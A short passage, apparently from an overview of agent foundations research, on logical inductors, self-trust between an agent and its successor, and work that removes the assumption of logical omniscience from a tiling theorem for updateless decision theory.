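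But A_k relies on proofs. If the successor also acts on prices, the agent has to trust those prices, but the self-trust theorem covers only an inductor's own later prices, not those of a different algorithm. Logical inductors also don't choose actions, so someone has to add a decision rule and show that the agent would keep it. *Seeking Collaborators* describes self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modification.

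*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* takes up that task for updateless decision theory. The tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues uses logical omniscience in four places, and the note replaces all four uses with one condition on a logical inductor. The condition only has to hold for a minimal collection of sentences.
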